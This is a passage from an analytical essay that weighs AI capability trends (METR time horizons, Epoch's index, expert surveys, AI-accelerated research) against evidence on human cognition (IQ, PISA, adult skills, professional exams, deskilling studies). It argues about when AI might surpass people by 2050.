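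Each doubling of the time a task takes humans may not make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rises steadily. About three of the four doublings in time horizon between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fall within that range, so they exaggerate how much the models improved. The later growth doesn't have this problem. From February 2025 to February 2026, the horizon rose from one hour to about 12, doubling every 3.3 months. Using the lower bound of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6, it doubled every five months.

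*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes an update that METR released in November 2026, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models were weaker on tasks that required judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

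### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers a wider range of tests, combining scores from more than three dozen benchmarks. Epoch AI includes a model only if it has scores on at least four. The method resembles the item response theory that Luo and colleagues applied to medical questions, but it uses whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Epoch estimates each benchmark's difficulty using models that were tested on several benchmarks, then gives every model the capability score that best fits its results. This makes it possible to compare models that were tested on different benchmarks.

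Epoch AI's scores use arbitrary units. Globaia explains that Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. OpenAI's o1 scored about 143 in December 2024, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167, according to Epoch's September 2026 page on the model. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that the rate of improvement rose in April 2024 from about 8 points a year to about 15.

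The index includes no human score, so it can show whether AI progress is speeding up but not when AI will surpass humans. To estimate a date, forecasters convert the index to time horizons. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon doubles 2.8 times a year, or once every 4.3 months. This agrees with the recent METR trend but doesn't independently confirm it, because the rule comes from the models METR had measured.

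### From twelve hours to a working year

The time it takes a horizon h to reach a target H is

time = doubling time × log₂(H/h)

A person works about 2,000 hours a year. Going from 12 hours to 2,000 takes log₂(2,000/12), or about 7.4 doublings. Counting from February 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6:

| Doubling time | Time needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.5 years | August 2028 |
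| 7 months | 4.3 years | June 2030 |
| 12 months | 7.4 years | mid-2033 |
| 39 months | 24 years | early 2050 |

The date would slip to 2050 only if the average doubling took more than five times as long as it did from 2019 to 2025. The starting point matters much less. Moving from the bottom to the top of the confidence interval around the 12-hour estimate shifts the date by a little over a year if doublings take four months, and by about two years if they take seven.

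The calculation uses a 50% success rate, which is often too low for real work, such as preparing tax returns. Raising the standard to 80% delays the projected date but still leaves it well before mid-century. Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at four hours. Reaching a working year from there would take nine doublings, or 3 to 5.2 years. METR expects horizons at still higher success rates to follow a similar trend, though it would need many more very short tasks to measure a 99% horizon.

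The extrapolation also assumes that well-specified software tasks represent cognitive work in general, which METR rejects. Its tasks require no prior knowledge of the project, whereas much professional work depends on knowing the client, colleagues and past problems. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other kinds of work, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon for one kind of work is 1,000 times shorter, it is about ten doublings behind. Catching up would take another 3.3 years if horizons for that work also double every four months, or 5.8 years if they double every seven.

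AI companies' records of their own research can be used to check benchmark trends against real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks the company's agents finished on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Naam calculates from such data that the 80% horizon, the length of task AI completes 80% of the time, is only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The benchmark trend would predict horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

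His first point is strong, but the second depends on the success rate he chose. Putting METR's kind of curve through OpenAI's two figures for each month, with each range represented by its geometric midpoint, gives these rough horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| 80% | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the benchmark trend, while the 80% horizon barely moved. Agents became much better at hard tasks but still failed many short ones, which is the jaggedness that Mitchell describes. Each curve has only two points, which is weak evidence, especially for the 80% row, which lies outside the range of the data. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports OpenAI's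 warning that researchers may also have delegated different tasks as the agents improved.

If the length of tasks AI can complete starts at 2.2 hours in October 2026 and doubles every five months, it would reach a working year in late 2030. If AI must be 80% reliable and task length grows by three minutes every seven months, it would not reach a working year by 2050 or for a long time afterwards. The extrapolation therefore depends far more on how reliable AI has to be in messy work than on anything in METR's statistics.

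### Asking experts

Surveys let respondents weigh such problems for themselves. AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, has run the largest. Its 2023 survey included 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some of them estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", assuming that science continues without major disruption. The median year for a 50% chance was 2047. The median was 2042 in a later survey, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Even these later answers precede nearly all the models in the METR table.

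*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the results of an April and May survey by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) of its standing panel of experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). FRI defines AGI as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median respondent gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If they do, the median forecast is 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters.

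An 80% chance of AGI by 2100, with half of that chance falling before 2050, means roughly a 40% chance by 2050. It would therefore be wrong to report that experts think AGI is more likely than not by 2050.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter predictions, expected earlier dates. In July 2026, their median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the "first general AI system" (about 1,900). The weaker milestone requires one system that can pass a Turing test, do well on a language puzzle and the SAT maths section, and learn a video game. The stronger one requires a system that can pass a harder Turing test, score highly on academic and programming questions, and use a robot to assemble a model car.

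| Who answered | What AI has to do | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus forecasters | Four tests, none physical | 2028 |
| Metaculus forecasters | Harder tests, plus assembling a model car | 2032 |
| AI researchers (fielded 2024) | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI researchers (fielded 2023) | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| FRI superforecasters | Every mainly non-physical occupation, if before 2100 | 2047 |
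| FRI experts | Every mainly non-physical occupation, if before 2100 | 2050 |
| AI researchers (fielded 2023) | Full automation of every occupation | 2116 |

Most rows differ both in the question and in who answered, so the table can't show how much of the spread is due to wording. The effect of wording is clearer in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which asked some respondents about every task and others about every occupation. Their medians were 69 years apart, even though an occupation is a collection of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. Either the researchers pictured different things when they read "task" and "occupation", or they had no settled view. In both cases, a median of 2047 is much less precise than it looks.

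The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a narrower milestone much sooner. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described AI taking over AI research and improving very quickly. After some hesitation, the group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote in November 2026 that this seemed to be coming in 2027 "after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), also expects rapid progress but puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 below 50%. He distinguishes this from AI that can do all digital tasks. Neither would mean that AI had surpassed people at everything, although a system that could automate AI research might soon produce one that could do all digital tasks.

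### How earlier forecasts turned out

Good and Moravec, like many early forecasters, expected too much too soon. Forecasts of test results in the 2020s have mostly been too low. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be under about 15 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and by early March she considered her forecast much too conservative. FRI wrote in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

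The dates forecast in surveys have also moved earlier. Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, the median forecast for when AI could do every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. A well-informed forecaster should expect to revise a date in either direction, so repeated shifts the same way suggest that earlier respondents gave too little weight to evidence they already had.

AI has improved at actual work more slowly than forecast. By Naam's estimate, the original *AI 2027* scenario had AI completing tasks by now that are more than 100 times as long as those it reliably completes inside the companies. A forecaster can therefore predict benchmark scores well and still be wrong about AI replacing lawyers or engineers. Step 3 depends on both predictions being right.

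### What could slow growth down

No input to AI can keep growing at its recent pace until 2050. If the industry spends $700 billion a year and raises that by half every year, in about 13 years it will be spending as much as the whole world economy now produces. Growth could slow earlier because power stations, transmission lines and chip factories take years to build. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that electricity and chip production would still allow a training run in 2030 about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's. On that estimate, growth could continue until about the time the seven-month trend reaches tasks that take a person a working year, but not much longer.

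So whether growth slows matters less than when it slows. If the horizon takes four months to double at first, and each later doubling takes 20% longer than the last, it will grow from 12 hours to 2,000 in under five years. If each doubling takes 50% longer, that growth will take about 13 years. It will take until 2050 only if each doubling takes about 70% longer.

The supply of human text is another limit. Epoch estimated the stock of public human writing at about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and expected developers to use it up between 2026 and 2032. Developers have partly replaced it with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This produces unlimited new training material where a program can check the answer, but it works less well where success is vague or takes years to become clear. A shortage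 of human text might therefore slow AI more in the parts of professional work that rely on judgement than in the parts that resemble an exam.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the cost of such methods will slow progress, and expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 discussion of his essays on the Effective Altruism Forum. Reinforcement learning began as a small part of the training budget. When it is 1% of the total, a developer can increase it tenfold and spend only 9% more. Once it is half, a tenfold increase makes the whole budget 5.5 times as large. Letting a model reason for longer also improves its answers, but the developer or customer pays for the extra reasoning with every question.

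Ord's argument fits the history well, because the ECI began rising faster at about the time reasoning models appeared, but it has not yet been tested. Through September 2026 the frontier was still rising at least as fast as Epoch's trend. If the boost from reasoning ran out and growth fell to the 6 points a year of non-reasoning models, the doubling time would be ten months, at five points per doubling. That would postpone working-year tasks to about 2032, still well before mid-century.

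At OpenAI, the median researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day to run at list prices in October 2026. Over 250 working days that is $600,000, more than most professionals earn. An AI can therefore outperform people without being cheaper, and the AI Impacts definition requires it to do both. The price of a given level of performance has fallen quickly, so cost is a stronger objection for AI's newest abilities than for those it has had for a few years.

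Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has a more basic objection. In a September 2026 Alliancy article, he calls LLMs "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that text leaves out most of what people and animals learn by seeing and acting, and that a system that predicts words has no model of the world in which to test a plan. On this view, extending current LLM trends cannot predict when AI will reach human-level intelligence.

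Results like those on ARC-AGI-3, where models work out unfamiliar games as they play, count against the strongest version of LeCun's claim. METR's findings on judgement give a weaker version some support. But he objects to a particular method, LLMs, and step 3 allows more than 20 years for someone to find another. He is himself trying to build systems that learn how the world works from video and other sensory data. If he is right about LLMs, the METR trend is of little use for forecasting 2050. A forecast would then have to rest on how often researchers make fundamental discoveries, and nobody has a reliable curve for that.

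### AI that speeds up AI research

Growth could also accelerate, because AI now does part of the research that improves it. This is the practical version of Good's intelligence explosion. Suppose the next generation of models takes 12 months to develop, and each generation cuts the time for its successor by 30% while the remaining problems become 20% harder. Each generation then takes 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84 times as long as the one before, and the total time never exceeds 12/(1 − 0.84) = 75 months, however many generations there are. If the problems become 50% harder instead, the factor is 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05, and progress slows down. Real research would hit other limits long before it produced an infinite number of generations, but the example shows why modest changes in the assumptions produce such different forecasts.

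METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence. METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company interviewing employees and examining data on unreleased models. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a speed-up of 1.9 times on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

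METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speed-up in Anthropic's model improvement. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but couldn't account for how long it lasted. METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of it. If so, Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help.

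Few people can check this because Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a reply from Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, who agreed with many of the conclusions but found it "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research. METR reached its own conclusions and took no payment, but it depended on Anthropic for access.

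The published figures are also consistent with a smaller effect. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. Naam points out that Anthropic had been behind the frontier, and that a company that is catching up can improve faster than the field as a whole. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. According to iXBT, OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than Epoch's long-run figure of 14.

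The estimate may also be too low. If AI takes over more of the research, progress could be faster in the next year than in the last. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the following 12 months, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR had little confidence in that finding and had changed its mind several times. The size of the speed-up also surprised specialists. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

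Anthropic's employees thought the latest model made them about 12 times as productive, in informal polls that METR treated as very weak evidence. Even if they were right, the company as a whole could be moving only twice as fast. Speeding up 55% of the work twelvefold and leaving the other 45% unchanged has just that effect:

1 / (0.45 + 0.55/12) ≈ 2.0

If the second part never got any faster, perfect AI help with the first could speed up the whole by a factor of at most 1/0.45, or about 2.2. The pace would then depend on the work that AI can't yet do. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Its researchers credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, and still considered themselves better than AI at choosing which ideas to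 pursue. One of them doubted that this advantage would last long.

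## Whether human cognition is keeping pace

Whether people keep an advantage over AI also depends on what happens to their own abilities. According to step 4 of the argument, human cognitive performance is rising slowly, not at all, or falling. "Human cognition" could mean any of four things here:

- biological capacity, meaning how well the human brain can learn and reason, whatever use people make of it;
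- measured skill, meaning how well a population does on tests of reasoning, reading or mathematics;
- what a person can do with tools, from pencil and paper to a chatbot;
- what a society knows collectively, including things that no single member knows.

Brain capacity, unaided skill and performance with tools can move in different directions. Since pocket calculators became common, many people have probably got worse at long division, yet they make fewer mistakes in their household accounts, and their brains are much the same as their grandparents'. Nearly all the evidence for step 4 concerns measured skill. It includes real declines in many wealthy countries, but most began before chatbots existed.

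### IQ scores

For most of the twentieth century, average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. IQ scores have a standard deviation (SD) of 15, so the gain was about 0.2 SDs a decade. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* (Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimated worldwide gain of about 30 points between 1909 and 2013.

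Part of the rise in IQ scores between 1909 and 2013 must reflect something narrower than general ability, such as practice with abstract puzzles. By the standards of 2013, the average person of 1909 would score about 70, around the level at which psychologists consider a diagnosis of intellectual disability. It is hard to believe that the people who built the first aeroplanes and telephone networks had such low general ability. Part of any later fall in scores could also reflect something narrower.

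The gains have since slowed or reversed in some countries. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* cites a review that found declines in seven European countries among people tested between 1975 and 2012. Norway has some of the best data because its military tested nearly every young man. According to Reason, the average score rose from 99.5 for men born in 1962 to 102.3 for those born in 1975, then fell to 99.4 for those born in 1989. That is a gain of about 2.2 points a decade followed by a loss of about 2.1. Men take the test at around 18 or 19, so scores began to fall in the mid-1990s.

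Some researchers blamed genes for falling IQ scores. If less able parents have more children, each generation inherits slightly less potential, though better schools and nutrition might hide this for a while. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018) tested this in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* by comparing brothers. A younger brother is no more likely than an older one to inherit the worse genes, so a genetic decline would appear between families but not within them.

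They describe the method in TheScienceBreaker's *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*. Their main analysis used families whose first two children were boys and adjusted for three things:

- Younger brothers tend to score lower than older ones, by an amount that can change over the years.
- The brother of a very high scorer usually scores closer to the average.
- Toward the end of the period, more men had no score, and these men tended to have low-scoring brothers, so the raw averages understated the decline.

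With these adjustments, the rise and the fall within families matched those between families. A simpler analysis that adjusted only for birth order showed a substantially smaller decline within families, so the close match depends on the other adjustments. Even the simpler analysis showed some decline between brothers, which genes can't explain. The cause must be something in the environment that changed over time, but the comparison can't identify what it was.

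### Ability or the test?

How well a test suits the people taking it can change between two brothers' birth years. Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025), in *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, found that the Norwegian decline came mainly from the tests of word comprehension and numerical reasoning, not from a fall in general ability. A likely reason, described in *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, is that the vocabulary test had become outdated and people had come to rely on digital tools for arithmetic. Conscripts who don't know an old-fashioned word may know newer ones that the test leaves out.

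Comparing two generations raises the same problem of measurement invariance as comparing a person with a chatbot. This problem has already overturned at least one result. Researchers reported in 2015 that French IQ scores had fallen between 1999 and 2009, but later analyses of the same data found no real decline. Total scores can also hide changes in how abilities relate to one another. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* reports that scores in Austria rose between 2005 and 2018 while the correlations between different abilities weakened.

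Oberleiter and colleagues have stronger evidence of a real decline. They compared 19,474 German 15-year-olds who took the same reasoning test in 2012, 2018 or 2022. In each of its 16 items, students picked the two missing elements in a sequence of geometric figures. The test passed a strict check for measurement invariance, and scores still fell by 0.34 to 0.38 SDs over the ten years, or 5.1 to 5.7 IQ points. The researchers report a slightly smaller decline of 4.7 to 5.2 points a decade because they count both 2012 and 2022 and so divide by eleven years.

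Between 73% and 87% of that fall had happened by 2018, and the last students took the test before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so chatbots did not cause it. Oberleiter and colleagues suggest that young people spend less time on activities that train this kind of reasoning, such as reading maps, solving puzzles and drawing. The test also moved from paper to computer between 2012 and 2018, when most of the decline occurred. The researchers' check would detect a change that made some items harder than others, but not one that made every item harder in the way that lower ability would, so the switch to computers could still account for some of the fall.

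IQ gains appear to have slowed in the United States. Publishers reset the average to 100 whenever they update an IQ test, so if the population has improved, people score lower on the new edition than on the old one. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024) compared the scores of 186 people who took both the 2008 and 2024 editions of a leading adult test. The researchers had expected a gain of three points a decade, but the difference implied 1.2. They list the small sample as a limitation, but a gain of three points still looks unlikely, because scores on the two editions correlate so highly (0.92) that the margin of sampling error is only about 0.6 points a decade.

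Science Norway reports a decline in a much larger American study of nearly 400,000 adults between 2006 and 2018. Averages may also hide opposite trends. Winter and colleagues cite a study of more than 10,000 American adolescents in which scores rose by about 3.5 points a decade among those with an IQ above 130 and fell by 4.9 among those below 70. Scores also rose among 13-year-olds and fell among 18-year-olds.

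### Schoolchildren and adults

The OECD's Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. About 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took part in 2025. The OECD (2026) reports that average reading scores in its member countries fell by 28 points between 2015 and 2025, and mathematics scores by 22. Both averages were the lowest in PISA's history. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* gives the timing:

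| | Reading | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend per decade, 2015–2025 | −27 points | −24 points | −7 points |
| Change, 2022–2025 | −14 points | −9 points | none |
| Decline began | after 2012 | mainly after 2018 | after 2009 |

Students at this age gain about 20 points from a year of schooling, though the OECD warns against converting every score change into years of schooling. Its estimates of a year's progress in mathematics range from about 7 points in Serbia to 29 in Scotland.

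Students took the 2022 tests before ChatGPT came out, so chatbots could not have contributed to the declines up to that point. Those declines make up about half of the decade's fall in reading, more than half of the fall in mathematics and all of the fall in science. Reading scores then fell another 14 points in three years, about as much as in the previous seven, so chatbots could have contributed to the faster decline. If they were weakening thinking in general, though, science scores should also have fallen after 2022, and they did not.

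The OECD found no single explanation for the decline. Between 2018 and 2022, students lost the most ground on reading tasks that involved evaluating or combining information, and the least on finding a single fact. They also had increasing difficulty with long texts. The share of students who answered simple reading questions quickly and wrongly rose from almost 7% in 2018 to 11% in 2025. Teachers reported spending more class time keeping order, and absences had become more common. The pattern of declines doesn't closely match school closures during the pandemic. Reading scores fell by 21 points in Sweden, which kept its schools open, and by nine in Colombia, which closed them for about 20 weeks.

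Students may also have tried less hard. PISA has no consequences for students, and in most countries they reported less effort in 2025 than in 2018 or 2022. The OECD checked for measurement problems and concluded that they were unlikely to explain the decline. But a student who doesn't bother with a long text scores the same as one who can't understand it, even though the first would do better on an exam that mattered. It is therefore unclear how much of the decline comes from effort, although losing the habit of concentrating could itself do lasting harm.

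The decline is also not universal. Türkiye's scores trended upward over the decade, by 62 points in science and about 35 in each of the other subjects. Across the OECD, the best science students scored as well in 2025 as in 2006, while the weakest had the lowest scores since the tests began. The proportion of top performers in reading and mathematics fell by about two percentage points. Future doctors and lawyers are mostly stronger students, so the average decline overstates the decline among them, at least in science.

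For adults, the OECD runs the Survey of Adult Skills, which tests people aged 16 to 65. The OECD's *How adults' proficiency in key information-processing skills has changed* compares the 2023 results with those from six to eleven years earlier. The 27 countries and economies that took part both times divide as follows:

| | Average rose | No significant change | Average fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literacy | 2 | 14 | 11 |
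| Numeracy | 8 | 12 | 7 |

Adult literacy scores were mostly stable or falling, but more countries improved in numeracy than declined. Finland gained 15 points in literacy and 17 in numeracy. Poland lost 31 and 21, though the OECD advises caution with the Polish results because many respondents had unusual patterns of answers. According to the OECD's *Adult skills in literacy and numeracy declining or stagnating* (2024), the lowest-scoring 10% lost ground in most countries while the top 10% improved. Interviewers collected the newer data in 2022 and 2023, too early for chatbots to have had much effect.

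The survey also changed between rounds in ways that complicate comparison. A quarter of the earlier respondents answered on paper, while everyone used a tablet in 2023, and the newer test put more emphasis on digital texts. The OECD repeated many of the old questions to link the two scales and widened its margins of error to allow for the changes. Populations had also come to include more older people and immigrants, who tend to score lower on these tests.

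Comparisons by education can also mislead because a rise in the number of graduates can lower the average score of both graduates and non-graduates, even if nobody's score changes. Suppose five adults score 200, 240, 260, 280 and 300, and the top two have degrees. Graduates average 290 and the others 233. If the person with 260 also takes a degree and learns nothing from it, the averages fall to 280 and 220. Literacy among adults with higher education fell in 13 countries and rose only in Finland, but this may not mean that degrees have lost their value.

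### Are exam candidates doing worse?

Jack Castonguay, an accounting professor at Hofstra University, applied the argument to professional exams in Bloomberg Government's *CFA, CPA Exams Prove Valuable Skills* (2025). He wrote that LLMs were doing better on the CPA exam for accountants and the CFA exam for financial analysts, while human candidates were doing worse. He gave no pass rates and acknowledged that the rates had stayed within historical norms.

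The CFA Institute's *CFA Program candidate exam results* lists these pass rates, in percent:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 1963–2026 | 41 | 46 | 55 |
| Average, 2022–2026 | 41 | 46 | 49 |
| August 2025 | 43 | 44 | 50 |
| November 2025 | 43 | 42 | no exam |
| February 2026 | 45 | no exam | 50 |
| May 2026 | 39 | 43 | no exam |

Level I pass rates show no sign of a decline. The August 2025 rate, the latest when Castonguay was writing, was two points above the average since 1963. Over the four recent sittings, about 42% of candidates passed, slightly more than the five-year average. His case is stronger at the higher levels, where recent pass rates are a few points below the long-run averages, but the Level III rate has hardly changed within the past five years. The CPA exam is even harder to compare over time because its organisers restructured it in January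 2024.

A pass rate is a poor measure of ability because it also depends on who takes the exam and what pass mark the CFA Institute and its standard setters choose. The CFA Institute (2026) reports that 59% of first-time candidates passed Level III in February 2026, compared with 34% of those who had postponed the exam at least once. If only these two groups took the exam and 64% were first-timers, the pass rate would be 50%. If half were first-timers, it would be 46.5%, even though neither group had become less able.

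Castonguay also wrote that if the exams show only minimum competence, the small changes in pass rates are probably statistical noise. But the Level I drop from 45% to 39% between February and May 2026 is too large to be chance. With more than 24,000 candidates at each sitting, chance would rarely move the rate by even one point. A different mix of candidates or a harder paper could easily explain the drop. On a bell curve, a shift of only 0.15 standard deviations in candidates' scores would be enough.

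### Comparing the rates of change

Chatbots' exam scores rose far faster than any human average. Martínez estimates that GPT-3.5 scored at about the 2nd percentile of first-time bar exam candidates and GPT-4 at about the 62nd. On a bell curve, the 2nd percentile is 2.05 SDs below the mean and the 62nd is 0.31 above it, so scores rose about 2.4 SDs in one generation of models. At 0.2 SDs a decade, the Flynn effect would take 120 years to produce the same gain.

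A standard deviation (SD) on the bar exam may not be equivalent to one on an IQ test. The bar exam's SD describes differences among law graduates, who have similar educations, while an IQ test's SD describes differences across a whole population. A one-SD gain on the bar exam may therefore be a smaller change in ability. The chatbot's gain also comes from a single exam, and the chatbot's training data contained a lot of preparation material for it. Martínez's percentiles don't make the gain measurement-invariant.

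The comparison also sets an individual product against a population average. People also improve by 2.4 SDs on the bar exam when they go to law school. A first-year student who sat it would probably finish near the bottom, and might finish above the middle three years later. Education is the closest human equivalent of training a new model, and it raises performance much faster than the Flynn effect does. But every person has to repeat the process, while a developer can copy a trained model as often as customers will pay for it.

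The comparison shows that changes in human cognition matter little for the date when AI surpasses it. If IQ scores rose by three points a decade until 2050, the total gain would be about 0.5 standard deviations. If they fell at Norway's former rate, the loss would be about 0.3. Either change is small compared with what one generation of models gained on the bar exam, even if the reported gain is several times too large.

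The OECD has compared AI with adults more directly. For a 2023 report, it asked computer scientists whether the AI of 2021 could answer the questions in the Survey of Adult Skills. They judged that it could answer about 80% of the literacy questions, compared with 55% in a similar exercise in 2016, and about two-thirds of the numeracy questions. Using the same questions for both avoids having to convert an exam percentile into IQ points. But these figures are expert opinions, and the experts disagreed a good deal about numeracy. A person and a machine may also use different abilities to reach the same correct answer.

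### Does using AI weaken skills?

The declines in IQ and school results mostly began before AI was widely used, so they can't show that AI erodes human ability. Testing that claim requires studies of people who use AI. The proposed mechanism is cognitive offloading, or using an outside aid to do mental work that one would otherwise do oneself. People who offload a task for long enough may lose the ability to do it, which is called deskilling.

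People readily hand mental work to machines. Terziyan and colleagues cite experiments by Wahn and others in which participants tracked moving objects on a screen and could hand the job to an algorithm. They handed over about half the work, and about 80% when the experimenters told them the algorithm was perfect. This was sensible and doesn't show that anyone got worse at tracking.

An older, less reliable study in the same list, by Sparrow and colleagues in 2011, concluded that people who expect to find information online remember less of it and instead remember where to look. In 2018 a team that repeated 21 prominent social science experiments failed to reproduce the one taken from this study. Sparrow's other experiments may still hold, but the paper is weak evidence for a claim about how technology changes memory.

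The best-known evidence of deskilling in a profession comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopies by Budzyń and colleagues. At four endoscopy centres in Poland, doctors had started using AI that highlights possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from before the AI was introduced with 648 performed without it afterwards. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

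A drop of six percentage points could matter to patients, because a doctor who misses an adenoma can't remove it. Based only on the number of patients, the 95% confidence interval for the drop is about 1.5 to 10.5 points. The true interval is wider because each doctor examined many of the patients. The researchers reported a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma. The raw percentages give 27%, so the published figure presumably adjusts for differences between patients.

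The study supports deskilling but does not prove it. It did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so other factors, such as changes in workload or patients, could have contributed to the drop in detection. The doctors may also have kept their ability to spot adenomas but paid less attention when the AI was off because they had come to expect its help. A stronger test would introduce AI at randomly chosen centres and then measure how quickly detection recovers when doctors work without it, because slow recovery would point to lost skill rather than inattention.

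Bastani and colleagues (2025) did run a randomised trial, with about 1,000 Turkish high school students. In mathematics practice sessions, one group had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, another had a version with instructions to give hints like a tutor, and a third had neither. Everyone then took a test without AI. The results relative to the third group were:

| Group | Practice problems | Test without AI |
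|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Tutor version | 127% better | no significant difference |

Students with the ordinary chatbot could ask for the answer, so they got more practice problems right but learned less. The tutor version avoided this harm, so the tool's design matters at least as much as whether students use AI. Students with the tutor version did much better in practice, but no better on the test. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have badly overestimated what either group had learned.

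Terziyan and colleagues list this trial as evidence of cognitive degradation, but the students learned new material less well than they otherwise would have, rather than losing a skill they already had. The trial also covered a short period and one subject, so it can't show what years of using chatbots would do. In a profession, losing skills and failing to learn them would appear as problems at different times. Experienced doctors who lose a skill might recover it with practice, but a generation of trainees who never learned it would have to start from scratch.

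Later evidence on learning is mixed and depends on how students use the tool. In a randomised trial by Kestin and colleagues (2025), which Terziyan and colleagues cite in support of AI, 194 Harvard physics students learned 0.63 SDs more from an AI tutor than from an active-learning class, and spent 49 minutes instead of 60. This doesn't contradict the Turkish trial, because the physics students also used a system designed for teaching.

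The OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* provides a much larger but weaker comparison. It reports that 46% of students in member countries used chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. Students who used AI for particular school tasks, such as drafting or summarising texts, scored about 20 points lower in science than those who didn't, a gap of about a year of schooling. Those who used AI weekly for general purposes scored about the same as non-users. The gap could mean that letting AI do the drafting harms learning, but students who already struggle also have more reason to ask for help. The Turkish trial makes the first explanation plausible, but a survey at a single point in time can't show how much of the gap that explanation accounts for.

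### People with their tools

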